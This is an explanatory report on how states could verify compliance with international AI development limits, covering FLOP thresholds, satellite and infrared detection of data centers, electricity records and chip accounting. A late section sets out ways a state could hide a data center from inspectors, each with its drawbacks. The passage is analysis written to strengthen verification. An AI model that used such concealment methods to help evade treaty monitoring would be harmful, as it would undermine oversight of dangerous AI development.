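# How States Could Verify Compliance with International AI Development Agreements

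## What an AI agreement would restrict and what there is to check

Verifying an international AI agreement means checking whether states that have promised to limit AI development are keeping that promise. It is still mostly theoretical. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted such agreements because they fear that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, but the United States and China, whose participation the drafts depend on, have not signed one. The drafts all start from the fact that training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialized chips. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to hide a large physical operation.

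### Chips, training and FLOP

AI chips are processors designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. To compare facilities that hold different chips, analysts usually convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, based on the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer chips are faster. Companies install the chips in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between thousands of chips.

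The chips train and run models. A model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights over a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both, so counting them does not show whether they are being used for training or inference.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are related as distance is to speed. They are easy to confuse, partly because "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains.

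Ideally an agreement would limit dangerous capabilities directly. But the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. A limit on FLOP applies before training. Hardware is also much easier to police than software. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing capacity to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy.

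### The two violations

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to detect two kinds of violation, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. A training run is unauthorized if it breaks the agreement's rules on development, typically by using more FLOP than allowed or going ahead without a required license, though the rules could also cover training data or algorithms. A data center is unauthorized if it breaks the rules on facilities, for example by exceeding a limit on computing capacity or on the networking between chips.

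Caps on facilities and caps on training runs call for different evidence. A facility cap limits computing speed, and inspectors can check it by finding the building and counting the chips. A training-run cap limits the total computation used over weeks, so checking it requires knowing what the chips did in that time. A data center that complies with the facility cap can still host a forbidden run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, et al., 2025) adds that where the cap applies to individual chips or devices, a developer could split one large run into many smaller ones that each stay under it.

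Some drafts also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban algorithm research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same chips. Counting chips does little to verify compliance with that ban, so the paper proposes using interviews and whistleblowers instead.

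Verification establishes whether a state has broken the agreement, and enforcement is what other states do about a breach, from sanctions upward. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxes, where an audit uncovers the underpayment and collecting the arrears is a separate step. They also use "enforcement" for measures that block a violation in advance, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Some chip designs would combine verification with this kind of enforcement, since a chip that can report a forbidden run might also block it.

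Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be early and reliable, two requirements they also find in a 1946 report on nuclear control. A violation should be very likely to be detected, and the warning should come before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage in AI. Late warnings are especially harmful here because a training run produces a file. Once the run is over, the state can copy the weights to places where no inspector will look, and shutting the data center will not remove those copies. But a data center takes long enough to build that there is some hope of noticing it before it has trained a model.

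The reliability of verification affects whether states reach an agreement at all. A government that expects to miss its rival's cheating has good reason to stay out, or to cheat first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has in the past.

### Where four proposals draw the line

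Proposals that agree on limiting FLOP still differ by a factor of a thousand on the number.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose the lowest limit. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train some openly available models. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

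Aguirre's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had used when he wrote, so developers could still build larger models. The limit covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, including inference, whereas Scher and colleagues count only training. Aguirre also proposes a speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity, and mandatory reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for averting human extinction from AI, has the same 10²⁷ FLOP limit and a lower speed cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026).

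Koopmanschap and Barten list the remaining figure, 10²⁵ for Al Ramiah and colleagues, as a strict threshold, meaning a ban. But where Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds, they mention 10²⁵ as an example of the "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a monitoring tier. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so perhaps the group intended the stricter reading.

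Other drafts would reserve development of the most compute-intensive models for an international body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one in which a joint laboratory develops models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and a ban starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

MIRI argues for a limit as low as 10²⁴ because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce superintelligence, so the limit should err on the side of caution. Progress in algorithms is another reason for a low limit. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks that recent progress has been faster. At the threefold rate, a 10²⁴ run two years from now would match a run of about 9 × 10²⁴ today.

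Some readers of MIRI's explanation suggested its compute threshold was too low, and others that it was too high. One pointed out that the EU's AI Act singles out models only from 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 only from 10²⁶, so politicians may find the proposal extreme. Another thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which is about 27 hours on a single H100 and which no treaty could police. The second objection is more fundamental, because verification through chips works only if dangerous AI keeps needing a lot of them. MIRI itself describes its threshold as a gamble.

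### From FLOP to chips and days

An inspecting party looks for some number of chips running for some length of time, so a figure in FLOP has to be converted into chips and time. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs achieve less, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If a run achieves 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 86,400 seconds of a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

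A training run of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth as large. The same 10,000 chips could finish it in under three days, and 1,000 chips could do so in about a month.

| Limit | Chip-days | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 29,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 290,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
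| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) | 29 million | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |

A low threshold makes it harder both to monitor known sites and to find covert ones. An inspector who visits a 10,000-chip site once a month could miss a 10²⁴ run that began and ended between visits, and a covert site of 1,000 chips is harder to find than a larger one. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ run, but it chose not to give this much weight. The problem also grows as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips running for a month today will take about 1,100 in two years. If the agreement lowers its threshold to keep up, inspectors will have to look for ever smaller sites.

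Scher and colleagues try to close the gap by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's figure is 730 days, which implies about two and a half times as much useful work per chip. The number format probably explains the difference. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the cost estimates in the draft agreement are based on 8-bit training at half the peak speed. An agreement would therefore have to specify how to count operations of different precision, or the parties could argue about whether a run had broken it. MIRI admits that clusters of just over 16 chips probably cannot be found reliably, but it hopes that somebody would notice a run that lasted two years.

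### Ten methods and three tasks

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to catch violations and sort them by how much cooperation they need. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the inspected state's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access: inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chipmakers building chips that reveal their location and chips that report unauthorized use.

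Koopmanschap and Barten start from the chips instead. Chips that the inspecting party already knows about need monitoring, so that nobody uses them for a forbidden run. (Scher and colleagues would gather these into monitored sites.) New chips need following from the factory to a monitored site. And there are existing chips that a state has kept hidden, which somebody has to find. Putting the two schemes together gives roughly this:

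| | Monitoring known chips | Following new chips | Finding hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | | Customs data, financial intelligence | Remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers |
| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centers and AI developers | Inspections of chip factories | |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Chips that report their use | Chips that reveal their location | |

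The boundaries are loose, since an insider at a declared data center can expose a forbidden run there and customs records sometimes lead to a hidden site. Still, the right-hand column shows that finding hidden chips falls mostly to the methods a state can use alone. Inspectors with a right to short-notice visits can confirm a suspicion, but something else has to raise it first. New reporting features don't help with legacy chips, which were sold without them, unless the features can be retrofitted. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as thresholds come down. They add that if the parties can follow every new chip, the search is needed only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards.

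### Where diplomacy stands

Nothing the United States and China have announced limits AI training or data centers or provides for verification. The wider treaties that would do so were still proposals when Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed them in July 2026. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist. It is also disputed whether outsiders could verify China's compliance at all.

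So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI accidents. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). By mid-November, the emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, which cited Reuters. Communication was still mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

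Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding.

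A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would restrict the use of AI in war but not its development. It would also be harder to check than a limit on training, because satellites can photograph a data center but not a human's part in a military decision. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

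Other US actions make a limit on AI development look less likely. On the same trip, Trump declared that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

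## Finding data centers by satellite, heat and electricity use

An undeclared data center still must draw electricity and get rid of heat. Most of the equipment for this is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without the inspected state's permission. Intelligence agencies rarely publish what their satellites can find, so the best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps an open catalogue of large AI data centers.

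Epoch AI currently lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. The site with the most power, an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.037 GW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a little less power but more computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and had reached 44% by mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten still use the 15% figure.

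These percentages are a poor guide to the odds of finding a hidden site. Epoch focuses on very large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it has not tried to find everything in the missing half. But companies announce many of their big projects, which helps Epoch and would not help an inspecting party looking for a hidden site.

### From a rumor to a location

Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, and then use satellite images to find its exact location. In one case, they had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They had only one county to search and knew what they were looking for. A state with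 a covert facility would try to deny them both advantages.

Analysts sometimes find a site they weren't looking for. While trying to locate part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, Epoch found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of two large sites, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. One reason is that the public has trouble getting recent images, though a government with its own satellites would not. The other reason, which applies to governments too, is that a finished data center changes very little from month to month, so nothing draws an analyst's attention to it.

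The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As Wasil and colleagues describe, it routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. An AI agreement could work the same way. States would declare their data centers, and the inspecting party would compare the declarations with satellite images. It could then investigate undeclared buildings that looked like data centers.

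### What the images show

Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation around a large building. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, which take over if the main supply fails, are thin boxes in long rows, without fans. A substation changes the voltage of electricity from the grid. In the United States, substations are mostly open concrete lots full of metal frames and cables.

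Factories can have any one of these features, so Epoch looks for them in combination. A warehouse may be as big as a data center, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that its edges show only trucks and loading areas. Some features vary by country. Substations in China are often inside a building with only the cables visible, as are some in the United Arab Emirates. An analyst or a computer program trained on American sites might therefore do worse abroad.

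Most of these features are recognizable in satellite images when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground or less, but counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are too coarse to show fans but do show cleared land and new roofs.

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Builders clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, then install most of the cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists followed this sequence at a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation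 acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images let outsiders check the claim.

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, about 20 months passed between the start of land clearing in October 2023 and the first sign that a building was running, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Analysts may have much less warning than this, because the equipment that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings, such as cooling towers, is installed late. One Horinger building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. A March 2026 image showed that workers had added towers, and the building was operating by May.

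Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. In Memphis, the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center. Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. Treaty verification could work similarly, using images to compare a count with a limit, detect a violation and check later whether it was corrected. However, an inspected state can keep out aircraft and drones by closing its airspace, but it has no say over satellites in orbit.

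### Signs that a site is running

A finished data center may be empty or fully in use, so Epoch looks for signs of operation in ordinary satellite images. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears. Water vapor may also condense above a working cooling tower. At Horinger, Epoch used the smears and smaller clues, such as cars parked outside, to judge when buildings had started operating. It decided that one building was not yet running at full capacity in March 2026 because there was no vapor above its towers and a crane still stood over the roof.

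Infrared sensors measure heat more directly. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that the image shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu presented the image as near-real-time evidence of activity inside the site.

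That claim comes from SatVu, which sells thermal images and already knew where the mine was. The image is some evidence that infrared can show which parts of a known site are active, but much weaker evidence that it can find an unknown site. Heat also doesn't distinguish AI chips from the bitcoin-mining computers at this site, because both produce the same kind.

Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic, calling infrared "particularly promising" for concealed data centers because heat is hard to mask. Infrared probably works best as a supplement. Researchers writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describe an experiment in which analysts compared thermal and ordinary images to find subtle signs of nuclear proliferation. For data centers, the comparison could at least show that a supposed warehouse was giving off far more heat than a warehouse should.

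### Estimating capacity from cooling

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site's cooling equipment reveals roughly how much power its computers can use. Epoch identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The last step is a short formula:

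*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The division accounts for heat that the cooling equipment also removes from lights and power supplies. To get the facility's total power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies about 212 MW.

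Product specifications suggest that the model's estimates of IT power could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The results were closer in the cases that Epoch could compare with other evidence, falling between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data, which biases the comparison in the model's favor. In general, Epoch expects four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

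Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It caught the error because the building was far too small for that much power. The method does not work at all for some data centers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

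Other sources help correct the estimate when they exist. For the Stargate data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power. The sources implied 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An inspecting party would have fewer of these cross-checks for a covert facility.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Epoch's catalogue consists mostly of sites that use tens or hundreds of megawatts. A treaty with a low compute threshold would need inspectors to find much smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, at roughly one kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent, and ask how many ordinary buildings have similar cooling:

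| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | The chips fit in about 2,000 m², and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment; buildings with central chillers make up 19% of US commercial floorspace |
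| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units |

The largest data centers stand out because their cooling plants are big relative to their buildings. Cooling towers alone are weak evidence, since 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have them. Someone hiding a data center could therefore put the chips in a much larger building than the chips need, so that the cooling plant looks normal for the building's size.

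Not every large data center uses cooling towers. The one in Abilene has rows of air-cooled chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten associate with smaller sites. They put the capacity of each chiller at a few hundred tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), so a 10 MW site would need around ten. Ten chillers around a 2,000 m² building would still look odd, but the one or two at a 1 MW site would not. Cooling equipment therefore probably becomes gradually less conspicuous as sites shrink from 10 MW to 1 MW.

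Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, and the main evidence is a single experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program for telling data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

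Four misses cannot establish a general limit. A program that finds half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to succeed anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not show how small a detectable site can be. Analysts who spent more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods.

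The perfect score above 10 MW should also be treated with caution. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the sample, and their 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Amazon's standard buildings could be missed even without deliberate hiding, because they have no obvious fans outside for a program to recognize. Tens of thousands of chips, at close to a kilowatt each, would put such a building above 10 MW.

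False alarms are also a problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten's account omits them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. A search through a million buildings would then produce a thousand false leads. Even if the classifier found all five of a country's covert data centers, an analyst would have to check about 200 buildings for each real one. Analysts might manage that with sharper images and other evidence, but it would be far too many buildings to inspect on the ground.

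### Searching electricity records

A data center that looks like an ordinary building may still have an unusual pattern of electricity use. Most commercial buildings use more power during the day than at night, but a data center runs around the clock, so its demand is high and nearly constant. An inspecting party with a utility's records could search for customers with that pattern.

The first difficulty is getting the electricity records. Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as a method that states can use alone, and suggest that states could obtain grid data through espionage or place devices to measure activity on the grid. But Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement. A rival state's utility would probably cooperate only if the agreement obliged it to.

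Inspectors would need electricity figures for individual customers or, failing that, for individual substations, because a single 10 MW site would be too small to notice in a national total. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to judge whether the growth figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues offer this as a precedent, but the comparison used national statistics.

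Even with those figures, many electricity customers are hard to tell apart. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese facilities. Most of these data centers will have nothing to do with advanced AI.

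Smaller data centers are harder to identify by their electricity use because more other sites draw similar amounts of power. A steady 1 MW load could be a large hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. A 100 kW data center uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that electricity records and satellite images complement each other because they are independent. Together they can distinguish data centers from many other facilities. A smelter has the flat demand of a data center but looks different from above, while a building that looks like an office block would attract suspicion if it drew a constant 10 MW. The combination works less well for cryptocurrency mines, which have the same steady demand as AI data centers and, as the Rockdale image shows, cooling systems and transformers that give off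 heat in the same way. To tell the two apart, an inspecting party would probably need to know which chips the owner had bought or get someone inside.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Once analysts know how much power a site uses, they can estimate its computing speed in two steps:

*chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including overhead*

*FLOP/s = chips × peak speed × utilization*

The overhead covers the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

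A site full of H100s that uses 10 MW in total can power about 6,300 of them. Each chip uses up to 700 watts. When Epoch AI has no exact figure for a server, it multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the IT equipment, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives total facility power as about 1.3 times IT power. The total per chip is therefore 700 × 1.74 × 1.3, or about 1,580 watts.

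If the chips run at 40% utilization, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, the site performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in four to five days and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month and a half.

Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 10,000 H100s for 10 MW leaves out much of the overhead. On this calculation, 10,000 H100s would need nearly 16 MW, which would make them somewhat easier to find.

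The larger problem is that an inspecting party would not know which chips were inside. Epoch AI's estimates for real sites show that the power needed for the same computing capacity varies widely. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs only 0.85 kW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects an even lower figure for that site in 2028, as Google installs newer chips. The table applies these ratios to a 10 MW site with 7.7 MW of IT power, assuming utilization of either 50% or 20%.

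| Chips similar to those at | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 2.1 kW | 3,700 | 6.3 | 16 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.2 kW | 6,500 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 0.85 kW | 9,000 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 17,600 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

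The fastest case is about twelve times as fast as the slowest. The chip model accounts for nearly a factor of five and utilization for another factor of two and a half. To be safe, an inspecting party would have to assume high utilization and the best chips the state could have obtained. Under those assumptions, even quite small sites look capable of breaking the agreement.

Power meter readings can also understate a site's capacity. Average consumption at large AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with an average demand of 10 MW might therefore have equipment for 12.5 to 17 MW. Counting cooling units gives the site's capacity but doesn't show whether the chips are busy.

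Neither method can distinguish training from inference, so the FLOP estimate is only an upper bound on training compute and cannot show that a forbidden run took place. Power sensors inside a declared site can reveal more. This limitation may not matter much for a covert facility, because a large undeclared site would already violate most of the proposed agreements.

More efficient chips also allow larger clusters to stay below a given detection limit. At the 2028 ratio for Omaha, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 MW of IT power and less than 6 MW in total. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 MW, they could no longer reliably find a cluster of that size.

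### What it costs to hide a site

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that were not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect clusters near the upper end to be difficult to conceal. They also say deliberate concealment needs more research. All the concealment methods they and Wasil and colleagues discuss have drawbacks, and several make a site harder to detect in one way but easier in another.

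Building underground hides the data hall, but tunneling is slow and expensive, and the digging can attract attention. The Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial satellite images to identify new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. An underground site also needs power and a way to remove heat. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from its fans and compressors, but only from close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion and not for searching a country. Damping the vibrations could defeat the sensors.

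A hider could instead disguise the cooling equipment, which is the most recognizable feature of a data center in satellite images. One way is to pump the heat into a large body of water, but the site then has to be near the water and needs pumps and pipes, and the warm water may be visible in infrared images. Another way is to hide the chips inside a large factory that already has cooling towers, which avoids adding equipment outdoors. The hider would then need a real factory or a convincing imitation, and more people could notice the data center.

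Generating electricity on site keeps it out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any scale, and they note that American policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make it look normal. But generators need fuel, and gas turbines are easy to photograph, as xAI's were in Memphis. Wasil and colleagues mention the option of putting the data center inside a power plant, where the plant's own equipment and heat would help to hide it. However, the plant would sell less electricity than expected from its fuel consumption, and its staff would probably know about the data center.

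Splitting the chips among many small buildings makes each building harder to recognize. But it also creates more sites that somebody might report, and it can slow training because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances.

An agreement could make all these ways of hiding a data center riskier. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the START nuclear arms treaties, in which the United States and Russia promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use concealment that would impede such monitoring. A similar rule for AI would make deliberately disguising a data center a violation in itself, so other states could object before they knew what its chips were computing. They would still have to show that the purpose was concealment, since a company might put a data center underground for security or next to a lake for cheap cooling.

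## Following chips through customs and payment records

A state that hides a data center still needs chips to put in it, and buying and shipping thousands of chips usually leaves records. An outside state can use those records to draw up a balance sheet for a country it suspects:

*unexplained remainder = chips produced + chips imported − chips exported − chips located in known facilities*

A large remainder gives some idea of how big a hidden program could be, though it doesn't show where the missing chips are and may have an innocent explanation.

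### Counting chips from company accounts

Production is the easiest entry to estimate, because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips and many of them publish accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from data center hardware, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by splitting the revenue among chip models and dividing each share by that model's price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centers was $102.3 billion. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 2.6 to 3.4 million chips. Epoch's more detailed calculation gives about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation for 2024.

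The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the buyers' own accounts. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

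Some buyers disclose much more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in a filing for investors that it had 250,000 of them and 360 MW of power capacity at the end of 2024. A secret state program would never have to make such a filing.

### What remains unexplained

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's ownership data, report 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The difference matters when counting hardware, because one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

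The figures are also out of date, because they describe the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the same share were untraced, that would be about 11 million, up from 4.5 million.

Of those 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Many of the other owners are identifiable, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

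This bound is very rough because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not try to locate the chips, and the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all the chips they use. A company with Google's holdings could move 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of what it owns, to an unlisted building without changing the ownership figures. A hidden cluster could therefore consist entirely of chips that count as traced. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had identified the facilities housing just 15% of the 20.2 million. Subtracting only chips with a known location would therefore leave a much larger remainder, about 17 million.

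The estimates are also too imprecise to support a bound of one million. Epoch estimates Google's custom chips alone at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million. The total leaves out $21 billion of stock that Nvidia had not sold or delivered at the end of 2025, and chips can take months to go from sale to operation. Chips that a state had made in secret would not be counted.

### Customs declarations and bank reports

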